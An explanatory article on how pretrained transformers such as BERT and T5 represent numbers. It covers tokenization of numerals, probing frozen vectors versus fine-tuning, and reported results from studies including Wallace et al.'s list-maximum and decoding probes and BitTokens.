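# Probing pretrained transformers for numerical understanding: what the tests show and where models fail

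## Numbers in BERT and T5, and two ways of testing them

Numeracy is the ability to understand and work with numbers. Spithourakis and Riedel gave this definition in *Numeracy for Language Models* (2018), with clinical and scientific documents in mind. Researchers have since applied it to language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict missing or following words. In text, a number is a string of characters. If a program treats 71 and 69 as two entries in a word list, nothing in the list shows that 71 is two more than 69. The program has to learn this from the words that tend to surround them, if it learns it at all.

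Most of the detailed tests concern two families of models from Google, BERT (2018) and T5 (2019). Google published the code and weights of both, so anyone can inspect their internal vectors or retrain them end to end, and researchers have tested how they handle numbers for years. Researchers still use T5 in newer work. Zausinger, Pennig and colleagues (2024) ran most of their experiments in *Regress, Don’t Guess* on it, and *Regression Language Models for Code* (2025) builds on an encoder from the T5 family.

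Some tests keep the model's weights (the values set during training) fixed after pretraining, while others first train the model further on the test's task. This choice can decide the result. Johnson, Mak and colleagues (2020), in *Probing for Multilingual Numerical Understanding in Transformer-Based Language Models*, tried both methods on BERT and two related models, using pairs of number words such as "twelve" and "fifteen". With the weights fixed, the models' vectors mostly held too little information to tell reliably which number was larger. After further training, accuracy passed 95%.

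### Tokens, embeddings and hidden states

BERT and T5 are transformers, a type of neural network that works on sequences of vectors. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, each a word, part of a word or a group of digits. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) used a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, and *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) used 32,000 for T5. Many numbers are not in the vocabulary, so the tokenizer splits them into pieces. *Estimating Numbers without Regression* (2023) gives the example of 799, which becomes 79 and 9.

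The model then looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, in a table where each column is the embedding of one vocabulary entry. In BERT-base, the smaller of the two original BERT models, each embedding has 768 values. The token 71 gets the same embedding in "71 years old" as in "Route 71". BERT adds a second vector for the token's position in the text and a third that marks which of two input sentences the token belongs to.

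The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in BERT-base. Each layer recomputes every token's vector by taking a weighted mix of the vectors around it and passing the result through a small network. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state, and the 71 of the road and the 71 of the birthday now have different hidden states. A hidden state can also combine the pieces of a split number, which a single embedding cannot do. Papers in this field often call both kinds of vector "embeddings", so it helps to check which kind an experiment used.

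### Pretraining, and what its loss ignores

BERT learns to predict tokens from their context. The training program picks 15% of the token positions at random, then replaces the token with a mask symbol at 80% of them, replaces it with a random token at 10%, and leaves it unchanged at the remaining 10%. The model uses the final hidden state at each chosen position to assign a probability to every entry in the vocabulary, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the original token. In a second task, the model predicts whether one sentence followed another in the source text. The training text came from books (800 million words) and English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words). Devlin and colleagues left out Wikipedia's lists and tables, which probably removed much neatly ordered numerical material.

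T5 has an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that writes the output token by token. Its pretraining also drops 15% of the tokens, but it replaces each unbroken run of dropped tokens with a single marker. Raffel and colleagues give the example "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week." If "for inviting" and "last" are dropped, a marker fills each gap in the input, and the model has to write each marker followed by the words it replaced. Later tasks also use text for both input and output, even when the answer is a number. One of them asks for a similarity rating between 1 and 5. Raffel and colleagues rounded each rating to the nearest 0.2 and had the model write it as a string, so that 2.57 became "2.6". This in effect made the task a choice among 21 labels.

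Both models train on the cross-entropy loss, which for each token to be predicted is

loss = −ln p(correct token).

The training loss depends only on the probability the model gives the correct token, not on how close its other guesses are. If the hidden token in "Her grandmother is 71" is 71 and the model gives it a probability of 0.2, the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61, whether the other 0.8 is on 70 and 72 or on 4 and "purple". Zausinger and colleagues note that when the answer is 2, the loss for predicting 3 is generally no lower than for predicting 9. *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (2026) is motivated by the same problem.

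Zausinger and colleagues also tested a loss that takes distance into account. They added a term that multiplies the probability of each number token by its distance from the right answer. If the answer is 2, full confidence in 3 adds 1 to the loss, before any weighting, and full confidence in 9 adds 7. They trained T5-base on more than 25 million mathematics questions, and the extra term raised the share of exactly correct answers from 64% to 75% on questions of the kinds the model had trained on, and from 37% to 43% on harder ones. They changed the loss while training on the task, starting from ordinary pretrained weights, so the result is only indirect evidence about what pretraining left out.

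Pretrained models may still have a sense of size. Numbers of similar size turn up in similar sentences, and a phrase like "two years older" could lead a model to encode how ages relate. In *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019) found more numerical information in pretrained vectors than they had expected, but left open how training had put it there. Johnson and colleagues suggest in one place that masked-word training favours finding words that fit over learning what they mean, but elsewhere they doubt that pretraining caused the weak results on comparisons. The training loss does not directly reward knowing that 71 is larger than 69, so experiments are needed to show whether models learn it anyway.

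### The abilities under test

Magnitude is the size of a number. A typical test checks whether the value 71.0 can be recovered from the vector for "71". Some tests check only the order of magnitude, which is the size to the nearest power of ten.

Ordering means picking the larger of two numbers, finding the largest in a list, or sorting a list. A model can order some numbers without using their magnitude. A whole number with more digits is always larger, so a model could order 7 and 4,812 by length alone. Wallace and colleagues therefore built their lists from numbers close in value. Pal and Baral (2021) did the same with T5 in *Investigating Numeracy Learning Ability of a Text-to-Text Transfer Model*.

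Pal and Baral also tested numeration, which is converting a number from words to digits, such as "fifteen thousand nine hundred three" to 15903.

A quantity is a number attached to a thing or a unit. In *Do Language Embeddings Capture Scales?* (2020), Zhang, Ramachandran and colleagues tested whether a dog's weight, which is mostly between 10 and 100 kg, can be predicted from BERT's vector for a sentence about a dog. Because dogs vary, the correct answer was a probability distribution over 12 size ranges. Newer models are tested on much the same tasks. The survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) includes comparison, sorting and conversion between formats, and gives "Is 9.11 greater than 9.9?" as an example of comparison.

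### Frozen weights and a probe

In the first procedure the pretrained model only supplies vectors. A second, much smaller model, the probe, learns to read a property off them. For magnitude it goes like this:

1. Take the integers from 0 to 99, shuffle them, and set 20 aside for testing.
2. Run each number through the pretrained model and store the resulting vector.
3. Train the probe on the other 80 vectors. It takes in a vector and puts out a value, and training adjusts the probe's weights to shrink the squared error.
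4. Apply the probe to the 20 vectors set aside and compare its outputs with the true values.

Wallace and colleagues worked this way, averaging over five shuffles. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the general form. A probe is a function g that maps f_l(x), the original model f's representation of input x at layer l, to some property z. Training changes only g. The simplest probe for a single value is linear. For BERT-base, it has 769 weights (one for each of the 768 entries in the representation, plus a constant), compared with about 110 million in BERT-base itself.

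If the probe returns something close to 71 for a number it never trained on, the vector must have carried information about size, though control experiments are needed to tell how much of the result is due to the probe itself. A failure is harder to interpret because it may reflect the choice of vector. BERT places a special token at the start of every input and uses that token's final hidden state as a summary for classification. Devlin and colleagues warn that this summary is not a meaningful representation of a sentence until fine-tuning, but Zhang and colleagues read their dog weights from it with BERT frozen. The choice of layer also matters. When Devlin and colleagues used frozen BERT-base to find names in text, the initial embeddings scored 91.0, the last layer 94.9, and the last four layers joined together 96.1.

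### Fine-tuning

The second procedure, fine-tuning, treats the pretrained weights as a starting point:

1. Load the pretrained model. BERT gets a new output layer with random weights. T5 needs none, because it writes its answer as text.
2. Feed in training examples with their answers, such as "Which is minimum in value among 15379 32373 42492?" with the answer 15379.
3. Compute the loss on each batch of examples and adjust every weight in the model, the embedding table included.
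4. Test the changed model on examples it has not trained on.

Pal and Baral did this with three sizes of T5 (60, 220 and 770 million parameters), and their largest training set for numeration had about 4,900 examples. T5 almost requires this treatment. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) points out that a T5 model pretrained only on dropped spans has never been trained to produce natural text, because every output in its training began with a marker. Such a model may fail a plain question about numbers because of the question's format.

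A model's score after fine-tuning reflects both what it learned in pretraining and what it learned from the task's examples, and the second part can be large. Raffel and colleagues trained their baseline model on GLUE, a standard set of language tasks, with and without pretraining. It averaged 83.3 with pretraining and 66.2 when it started from random weights.

An intermediate method is to add an output layer and train only that layer. *How to prepare your task head for finetuning* (2023) calls the output layer the "task head" and the rest of the network the "backbone", and refers to training the head alone as linear probing. If the output layer is linear, this is the same operation as the linear probe above, but practitioners use it to get a working classifier.

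| Procedure | What training changes | Trainable weights, BERT-base |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model with a linear probe | The probe | 769 for a single value |
| Output layer only | The output layer | 1,536 for a choice of two labels |
| Full fine-tuning | Every layer, the embeddings and the output layer | About 110 million |

Researchers can also train the output layer first and then fine-tune the whole model. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) recommends this order because the early updates of full fine-tuning can distort good pretrained features if the output layer starts out random, which can hurt performance on data unlike the training set.

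Whether a model is frozen or fine-tuned often makes little difference on ordinary language tasks. *To Tune or Not to Tune?* (Peters, Ruder and Smith, 2019) compared the two procedures for BERT-base on seven such tasks, and fine-tuning scored between 0 and 6.7 points higher. The frozen vectors were fed into sizeable task-specific networks, which are much larger than a linear probe. Still, one should not expect the change of procedure alone to produce a large gap on number tasks.

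### Test ranges and scores

In an interpolation test, the unseen numbers lie inside the training range, so a probe trained on 40 and 42 might be tested on 41. In an extrapolation test, they lie outside it, so a probe trained on numbers up to 99 might be tested on 250. Pal and Baral tested extrapolation by training T5 on number words below 10,000 and testing it on values from 10,000 up to a million.

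Accuracy is the share of correct choices. If a model finds the largest number in 4 out of 5 lists, its accuracy is 0.8. Interpreting this figure requires knowing the number of options, since random guessing gets about 0.2 when each list has five numbers.

Exact match is used when the model writes out its answer, and measures the percentage of answers that are entirely correct. If a model is asked to sort 90, 12 and 47 in ascending order and writes "12 90 47", it scores zero, the same as if it had written an unrelated word.

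RMSE, the root mean squared error, measures how far off numerical predictions are. It is the square root of the average squared error. If the true values are 10, 20 and 30 and the predictions are 11, 20 and 26, the errors are 1, 0 and −4, the mean of their squares is 17/3, and the RMSE is about 2.4. Squaring gives large errors more weight, and the RMSE also depends on the range of numbers tested. Always guessing the middle of the range gives an RMSE of about 29 for 0 to 99 and about 2,887 for 0 to 9,999, so an RMSE of 29 is no better than guessing the middle on the first range but excellent on the second. When Wallace and colleagues gave their probe random vectors, which carry no information about the numbers, it scored 29.9 and 2,883 on those two ranges.

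F1 suits tasks with several classes, such as predicting how many digits a missing number has. For one class,

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

Suppose a test has ten missing numbers, eight with two digits and two with five, and a model always answers "two digits". The two-digit class has 8 hits, 2 false alarms and no misses, so its F1 is 16/18, or 0.89. The five-digit class has no hits, so its F1 is 0. Macro F1 weights the two classes equally and comes to 0.44. Micro F1 pools the counts first (8 hits, 2 false alarms, 2 misses) and comes to 0.80, the same as accuracy when every item has exactly one label. A model that does well on common sizes and badly on rare ones will have a high micro F1 but a low macro F1.

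## How a written number becomes tokens

Before pretraining, a program builds the tokenizer's vocabulary from a large body of text, choosing strings that let it write the text in few pieces. Frequent strings therefore get their own tokens, while rare ones do not. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) points out that such schemes are designed to compress text, while the meaning of a numeral depends on its digits and their places. Which numbers get their own tokens is nearly arbitrary. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) give the example that 710 may get its own token while 711 does not.

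### Where the cuts fall

BERT's tokenizer, WordPiece, works from left to right. It takes the longest piece in its vocabulary that fits, then repeats this on what remains. *Estimating Numbers without Regression* shows that it can split 600 into 6 and ##00 (the two hash signs mark a piece that continues a word). T5 uses a different tokenizer that also splits numbers into pieces. According to *Towards Robust Numerical Question Answering* (2022), it divides 768 into 7 and 68.

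Two consecutive numbers can share no tokens. *Learning Multi-Step Reasoning by Solving Arithmetic Tasks* (2023) reports that RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT with a different tokenizer, keeps 520 whole but splits 521 into 5 and 21. The model therefore starts from unrelated embeddings for the two numbers and has to learn from context that they are one apart.

The pieces are also awkward to put back together. To get a value out of them, the model has to multiply each piece by a power of ten that depends on how many digits follow:

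- 799 → 79, 9: 79 × 10 + 9
- 768 → 7, 68: 7 × 100 + 68

The first piece stands for tens in one number and hundreds in the other, depending on the length of the next piece. But a token does not encode its length, because the model receives "68" as an entry in a list rather than as a pair of characters. Wallace and colleagues suspected that such splits explain why BERT's vectors represented numbers less precisely than those of ELMo, an older model that reads characters, but they did not test this by changing BERT's tokenizer.

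Newer models split numbers more regularly. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, distinguishes four policies: split every number into single digits; separate numbers from the surrounding text, then split them based on how often strings of digits occur; do the same, but first divide numbers into groups of three digits; or give numbers no special treatment. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* lists Qwen and the early Llama models among those that use single digits, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of one to three digits.

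The tokenizers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left. They split 1234 into 123 and 4, so it shares no token with 234. Starting from the right would give 1 and 234. Singh and Strouse found that splitting from the left hurts arithmetic and that splitting from the right improves it.

The survey *Representing Numbers in NLP* (2021) compares 18 published methods for getting numbers into or out of a model. Some change how numbers are written in the text, some change the vocabulary, and others change the network. The crudest method replaces each number with a placeholder and puts the original back once the model has written a formula. This avoids splitting numbers badly, but the model never receives the digits, so it cannot judge a number's size.

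### Splitting every number into digits

Splitting numbers into single digits requires only ten digit tokens and splits 520 and 521 the same way. In *Injecting Numerical Reasoning Skills into Language Models*, Geva, Gupta and Berant (2020) used this method for GenBERT, a model that starts from BERT's weights. GenBERT splits a number's WordPiece tokens into digits, so that ##00 becomes ##0 and ##0. They report that this substantially reduced the number of examples the model needed to learn numerical operations.

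Geva and colleagues trained GenBERT further rather than testing it with frozen weights. They first trained it on generated sums such as 517.4 − 17484 − 10071.75 + 1013.21 and on generated word problems, then fine-tuned it on DROP, a set of reading questions that require counting, comparing and adding. The generated data raised its F1 on DROP from 49.3 to 72.3. This gain measures the effect of the extra training data and is little evidence about the effect of how numbers are split into tokens.

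Even when a number is split into digits, the model still has to combine them to work out its value. *How to Leverage Digit Embeddings to Represent Numbers?* (2024) argues that pretraining teaches a model to combine the pieces of common words, but that many numbers appear too rarely for it to learn to combine theirs. It cites a test of FLAN-large, a T5 model further trained on instructions, using digit splitting. Performance dropped by 10% when the numbers in the same question were scaled to the thousands instead of written as plain integers.

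### Padding on the left

A digit's place depends on how far it stands from the right-hand end of the number, but most software lines text up on the left. Wallace and colleagues ran into this with a small convolutional network, which reads a word by sliding short windows over its characters. Such a network needs inputs of a minimum length, so the software fills short ones with blanks, by default on the right. With ∅ for a blank, the two layouts look like this:

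| Number | Padding on the right | Padding on the left |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 1 ∅ ∅ ∅ | ∅ ∅ ∅ 1 1 |
| 110 | 1 1 0 ∅ ∅ | ∅ ∅ 1 1 0 |

With right padding, the first position holds the tens digit of 11 but the hundreds digit of 110. With left padding, the last position always holds the units digit and the one before it the tens. Wallace and colleagues found that left padding substantially reduced the network's error on numbers it had not trained on, and that padding on both sides also helped, though they give no figures for the left-padding comparison.

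The network had no pretraining and was trained together with the probe that read its output, so it was neither frozen nor fine-tuned in the sense used for BERT and T5. Zhang and colleagues later described the result as a change to ELMo, which is also character-based, but in their appendix, Wallace and colleagues report it only for the network they trained themselves. The test has no direct equivalent for BERT, which receives tokens instead of characters.

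### Seven ways to write an addition problem

Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) tested the same idea in *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* by putting zeros in front of short numbers. They fine-tuned the 220-million-parameter T5 on questions such as "What is 52 plus 148?" and, between runs, changed only how the numbers were written. They trained each model on only 1,000 questions and averaged each result over five such training sets. About 90% of the test numbers had the maximum length for that run, so a score "at 15 digits" mostly reflects 15-digit numbers. An answer counted only if it was correct in full.

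| Written form | 832 becomes | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 832 | Poor at 2 digits, zero from 5 digits |
| Spaced digits | 8 3 2 | Falls with length, zero at 15 digits |
| Underscores | 8_3_2 | Falls with length, zero at 15 digits |
| Spaced digits with leading zeros | 0 8 3 2 | About 20% at 15 digits |
| Words | eight hundred thirty-two | 40–60% from 5 to 15 digits, fails from 20 |
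| Digits with powers of ten | 8 100 3 10 2 | Close to 100% up to 15 digits |
| The same, more compact | 8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0 | Close to 100% up to 15 digits |

The difference between the first and second rows shows how much T5's tokenizer hurts performance, because the model and the sums are the same and the added spaces only force one token per digit. Nogueira and colleagues' explanation is that an embedding is hard to map to a value when it sometimes stands for one digit and sometimes for two.

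Splitting a long number into single digits is not enough, however. To add two long numbers, the model has to match units with units and tens with tens, so it has to count the digits to the right of each one. Leading zeros fix the positions and help a little with numbers longer than 12 digits. The last two forms write each digit's place next to it, so the model doesn't need to count. Number words partly do this too, since "hundred" follows "eight", which may be why their accuracy holds steady over such a long range.

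The differences shrink with more training. With 10 million examples of addition with up to 30 digits, accuracy exceeded 99.9% for almost every form, and even the ordinary form was wrong only 2.1% of the time. T5 can therefore learn addition with its own tokenizer, but the tokenizer greatly raises the number of examples needed. This matters when comparing frozen and fine-tuned scores, because fine-tuning can teach a model to handle numbers that are split awkwardly, while a probe uses the vectors as they are.

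Pretraining also helped. With the compact powers of ten and 1,000 training examples, pretrained T5 reached 99.3% on sums of up to 15 decimal digits, while the same network with random starting weights scored zero. Nogueira and colleagues repeated the test in base 19, in which hardly anyone writes sums, and the pretrained model still reached 97.6%, which suggests that it wasn't relying on remembered sums. Even with the best written forms, though, the models did not learn a rule that works at any length, and those trained on up to 15 digits scored zero on 20.

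### Scientific notation in NumBERT

A year earlier, Zhang and colleagues had put the power of ten into the text once per number instead of once per digit. They pretrained NumBERT, a new version of BERT, on text with every number converted to scientific notation. The number 314.1, or 3.141 × 10², becomes 3141 [EXP] 2, where [EXP] is a new vocabulary entry that separates the digits from the exponent. The number 3,141 becomes 3141 [EXP] 3.

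A number's size depends mostly on its length and first digits, but ordinary notation gives every digit the same prominence. Zhang and colleagues thought BERT was using much of its capacity to work out size from this notation. Their new format puts the exponent in the last token, so all numbers from 100 up to 1,000 end in the same token. If a dog weighs 31 kg in one sentence and 42 kg in another, the model can link "dog" to the shared exponent and give little weight to the other digits.

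The format gives close numbers different exponents when they fall on either side of a power of ten, as 999 and 1,001 do. *Estimating Numbers without Regression* also notes that changing the notation doesn't change the tokenizer, which still splits the rewritten number into pieces, so 3141 may be split just as it was before.

NumBERT did about as well as BERT on ordinary language tasks. Zhang and colleagues then froze it and used linear probes to predict the sizes and prices of objects. The results were better than BERT's on one measure and slightly worse on two others. Because NumBERT was pretrained on converted text from the start, the experiment shows what a model can learn from such text, but not whether converting the input would help an existing BERT.

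### Anchors: a reference number next to each number

Another way to show a model the size of a rare number is to place a familiar one beside it. Sharma, Taware and colleagues (2024), in *Laying Anchors*, call the familiar numbers anchors and choose them by how often numbers occur in the training text. They extracted every number from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million tokens, and fitted a Gaussian mixture model to them. This describes the numbers as a blend of K bell curves:

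p(n) = Σₖ πₖ N(n; μₖ, σₖ²), with k running from 1 to K.

Here p(n) is the probability density at the number n. Each curve N has a mean μₖ, a width σₖ and a share πₖ of the total. Sharma and colleagues used 1,000 curves and took their means as the anchors. The means cluster where numbers are dense, and 41.8% of the numbers in this text have four digits (many are presumably years). The anchors are sparse above 10,000.

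They then inserted a special token and the nearest anchor after each number in the text. In their example, 5 is the anchor for both 0 and 10. A second version adds a token for whether the anchor lies to the left or right on the number line, which distinguishes 0 from 10. Each version also has a logarithmic variant, with anchors taken from the logarithms of the numbers, so that the gap between 10 and 20 is the same size as the gap between 1,000 and 2,000.

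Sharma and colleagues continued masked-word training of pretrained BERT on this text for six passes, but masked the anchors instead of random words. To predict a masked anchor, the model has to identify which reference value is close to the visible number. Unlike ordinary masking, this rewards the model for learning how far apart numbers are.

The tests that followed used frozen vectors, each the sum of BERT's last four layers. In the decoding test, a set of decision trees predicted the number's value. In the list test, a small recurrent network picked the largest or smallest number. The comparison models were GenBERT and MWP-BERT, which is BERT with extra training for mathematical word problems. The table gives some of the results for numbers that occur in the training text. The decoding error is an RMSE on a logarithmic scale, so lower is better.

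| Model | Decoding error, 1–100 | Decoding error, 1,000–10,000 | Decoding error, 10,000–10 billion | List maximum, 1–100 | List maximum, 1,000–10,000 | List maximum, 10,000–10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenBERT | 0.093 | 0.022 | 0.064 | 92.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| MWP-BERT | 0.063 | 0.015 | 0.054 | 93.0% | 85.0% | 79.0% |
| Logarithmic anchors | 0.028 | 0.005 | 0.038 | 92.0% | 88.5% | 81.5% |
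| Logarithmic anchors with direction | 0.173 | 0.005 | 0.038 | 89.0% | 90.5% | 88.0% |

Anchors reduce the decoding error for large numbers, including those absent from the training text. For such numbers between 1,000 and 10,000, the error was 0.003 for both logarithmic versions, against 0.010 for MWP-BERT. Below 100, results are mixed, and the version with direction did worse than both comparison models.

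The list results are weaker evidence. Most scores are multiples of half a percentage point, which would fit a test set of 200 lists, and with that few, a gap of two or three points could easily be chance. No version scores best throughout, and the plain anchors fell to 63% on list maximum between 1,000 and 10,000. The tables also do not include a BERT trained for six more passes over the same text without anchors, so they do not show how much of the gain comes from the anchors rather than the extra training.

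### One token for each number

All these methods except the placeholders still spread most numbers over several tokens. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, give each number a single token. Part of their motivation is that models use many tokens to do arithmetic accurately. They tested eight large models from 2025, which they told not to use calculators. GPT-5 got 97.8% of multiplications right with long written reasoning, using an average of 8,749 tokens per problem, but only 14.2% with minimal reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gives each digit its own token, also did poorly with minimal reasoning, getting 20.6% right.

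Their encoding, BitTokens, borrows the format in which computers store decimal numbers, known as IEEE 754 double precision. It writes a number as 64 binary digits, or bits: one for the sign s, 11 for an exponent E, and 52 for a fraction f between 0 and 1. The value is

v = (−1)ˢ × (1 + f) × 2^(E − 1023).

For 71, which is 1.109375 × 2⁶, the sign is 0, E is 1029, and f is 0.000111 in binary. For 69, only f changes, to 0.000101, so the two numbers differ in one of their 64 bits. Nearby numbers can differ in more bits. For example, 63 and 64 differ in six, because 64 is a power of two, where E increases by one and f resets to 0.

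The number then enters and leaves the model as follows:

1. A program finds each number in the text and computes its 64 bits, along with the 64 bits of its reciprocal, 1/v.
2. It rescales each bit from 0 or 1 to −1 or 1, fills the rest of the vector with zeros, and adds the result to a learned embedding that all numbers share.
3. When the model is about to write a number, it outputs the shared number token. A small output layer then predicts each bit of the answer from the last hidden state.
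4. Training applies a cross-entropy loss to each bit separately.

This loss does not track numerical distance either. If the answer is 7 (0111 in binary), predicting 8 (1000) gives a higher loss than predicting 3 (0011), although 8 is closer to 7, because 8 has more wrong bits. Kreitner and colleagues found that their models learned to handle this.

An earlier single-token method, xVal, multiplies one learned vector by the number's value, which leaves little precision when numbers span a wide range. Another, FoNE, encodes a number as sines and cosines of different frequencies. Multiplying the FoNE encodings of two numbers component by component (as complex numbers) gives the encoding of their sum, so addition is easy, but multiplication has no comparable shortcut. In binary floating-point format, multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents and multiplying their fractional parts,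 each with its leading 1.

To compare the methods, Kreitner and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models, with 117 million parameters, from random weights on a mix of web text and six number tasks. The scores below are the share of fully correct answers.

| Task | Tokens of up to three digits | Single digits | FoNE | BitTokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest or smallest in a list | 99.1% | 99.1% | 85.9% | 99.9% |
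| Sorting | 92.7% | 95.5% | 57.4% | 99.8% |
| Addition and subtraction | 92.6% | 96.2% | 76.7% | 97.7% |
| Multiplication | 29.0% | 78.4% | 16.4% | 97.8% |
| Division | 37.9% | 51.4% | 13.6% | 98.2% |
| Tokens per addition problem | 31.2 | 49.0 | 8.3 | 7.9 |

xVal scored 3% or less on all five tasks. For comparing and adding numbers, BitTokens mainly save tokens, since ordinary digits already do well. The large gains are in multiplication and division, and the division result depends on the reciprocal. In a model trained on division alone, leaving it out cut the score from 0.995 to 0.351 on a scale that measures how many leading digits are correct.

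The gains also depend on the order of training. Kreitner and colleagues gave the models easy multiplication and division problems before harder ones. Without that ordering, single digits scored higher than BitTokens on both operations. The multiplication score on the same scale fell from 0.991 to 0.385 for BitTokens and from 0.893 to 0.484 for single digits.

A model that writes a number as a single token also has to produce the whole answer in one step, whereas a model that writes digits can do part of the computation before each digit. When models were trained only to find the mean of a list, BitTokens scored 0.534 and single-digit tokens scored 0.965.

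## Reading a number's size from frozen vectors

The size of an awkwardly split number may still be recoverable, because the model's layers can recombine the pieces. To test this, Wallace and colleagues trained probes on frozen vectors from BERT and several older models. The idea came from NAQANet, a question-answering model for DROP that scored 49 F1 overall but 89 on questions that compare two quantities, such as whether Brazil or Uruguay exports more. NAQANet has no component for representing size, so Wallace and colleagues reasoned that its word and character vectors had to contain that information.

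### Three tasks and three probes

They gave each model bare numbers, without a sentence around them, and trained a separate probe for each of three tasks:

- **List maximum.** The probe receives the vectors of five numbers and has to pick the position of the largest. It is a small recurrent network that reads the list one vector at a time, then assigns a probability to each position.
- **Decoding.** The probe receives one vector and has to output the number's value. Wallace and colleagues tried a linear probe and a three-layer network.
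- **Addition.** The probe receives two vectors joined end to end and has to output the sum. It is again a three-layer network, and it never sees the value of either number, only the total.

They split the integers 80/20 into training and test pools, so every test list and sum uses only numbers from the test pool. If they had split the data by list instead, the same numbers would have appeared in training and testing, and the probe could have memorised each number's rank.

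The amount of training data differs a lot between tasks. Decoding has one example per number, so the probe trains on 80 vectors for the range 0–99 and on 8,000 for 0–9,999. The list task has 100,000 training lists and 10,000 test lists at every range. The addition task uses all pairs of numbers within each pool, or a random 10% of those pairs for the large ranges.

### Results within the training range

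The table gives accuracy for the list task, where guessing scores about 0.2, and RMSE for decoding with the three-layer network. Word2vec and GloVe are older methods that learn one fixed vector per word from the words around it. The last row uses the number's value on a logarithmic scale instead of a vector.

| Vectors | List maximum, 0–99 | 0–999 | 0–9,999 | Decoding error, 0–99 | 0–999 | 0–9,999 |
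|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 29.86 | 292.88 | 2,882.62 |
| Word2vec | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 2.34 | 18.77 | 333.47 |
| GloVe | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 2.23 | 13.77 | 174.21 |
| ELMo | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 2.35 | 13.48 | 62.20 |
| BERT | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 3.21 | 29.00 | 431.78 |
| Character network, untrained | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 2.64 | 9.67 | 44.40 |
| Character network, trained with the probe | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 2.50 | 4.92 | 11.57 |
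| The number's own value | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.20 | 11.23 | 275.50 |

BERT's vectors carry information about size. Their decoding error is 10% to 15% of the error from always guessing the middle of the range. But BERT has the largest decoding error of the four pretrained models at every range, and above 99 it also has the lowest list accuracy. Even the character network with random, untrained weights beats it throughout, so a good probe score can arise without pretraining.

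The results for addition are similar. BERT's errors were 4.56, 67.81 and 454.78 over the three ranges, compared with 0.94, 15.50 and 45.71 for ELMo. Guessing the average sum every time would give errors of about 41, 408 and 4,082. For numbers up to 99, ELMo, GloVe and word2vec had smaller errors on sums than on single values, probably because 80 training numbers make thousands of pairs.

Small differences in these figures mean little. BERT's addition error for 0–999 had a standard deviation of 30 across the five shuffles, nearly half the average error. In the notes to their released code, Wallace and colleagues warn that results vary a good deal between runs and recommend lightly tuning the probe's settings for each kind of vector for a fair comparison.

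### How close the numbers in a list are

BERT's accuracy on lists falls from 0.95 to 0.62 as the top of the range rises from 99 to 999, but its decoding error barely changes as a share of the range (3.2% and 2.9%). A loss of relative precision therefore doesn't seem to explain this drop. On the largest range, accuracy falls to 0.52 and the error rises to 4.3%.

Part of the explanation is that the lists get harder. When Wallace and colleagues first drew the five numbers at random, they were usually far apart and easy to tell apart. They therefore changed the procedure:

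1. Draw a starting number from the pool.
2. Draw an offset from a bell curve with mean 0 and a variance of 0.01 times the size of the range.
3. Add the offset to the starting number and round to the nearest number in the pool.

The typical offset is the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. For the three ranges it is √1 = 1, √10 ≈ 3.2 and √100 = 10. So when the range grows a hundredfold, the numbers in a list are only ten times further apart.

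If the starting number is 5,000, a list from the largest range might be 4,988, 5,003, 5,014, 4,995 and 5,009. The probe has to pick 5,014, using vectors from which the decoding probe recovers values with a typical error of 432. The table compares BERT's decoding error with the typical offset, calculated both from the procedure as the paper describes it and on the assumption that the standard deviation was actually 0.01 times the range.

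| Range | BERT's decoding error | Offset if 0.01 sets the variance | Error ÷ offset | Offset if 0.01 sets the standard deviation | Error ÷ offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | 3.21 | 1 | 3.2 | 1 | 3.2 |
| 0–999 | 29.00 | 3.2 | 9.2 | 10 | 2.9 |
| 0–9,999 | 431.78 | 10 | 43 | 100 | 4.3 |

The paper gives 0.01 as the variance, but Python's usual functions for drawing from a bell curve take the standard deviation, so the experiment could easily have used 0.01 as the standard deviation by mistake. The released code may not show which was used, because Wallace and colleagues heavily rewrote it after the paper and its results differ slightly. Relative to BERT's error, the lists become about 13 times harder if 0.01 is the variance, but their difficulty hardly changes if it is the standard deviation.

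But the offsets alone do not determine the gaps between numbers in a list, because step 3 rounds to numbers in the test pool. The pool contains a fifth of the integers, so its numbers are about 5 apart on average. Two different test numbers from 0–99 therefore usually differ by more than the offset of 1, and BERT's error of 3.2 is smaller than the typical gap. In the range 0–999, the error of 29 is several times the gap, whether that gap is 5 or 10. Either way, the lists get much harder between the first range and the second, where BERT's accuracy falls most.

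The last row of the results table supports this. When the vector contains only the number's exact value, the probe's score still drops from 0.99 to 0.68 on the same lists. Wallace and colleagues tried many network designs and settings but had trouble training a probe on this vector for large ranges. However, the trained character network still scores 0.88, so the lists are not impossibly hard, and BERT falls further than most of the alternatives. The decline in BERT's score therefore comes partly from how the test is built and partly from BERT's vectors.

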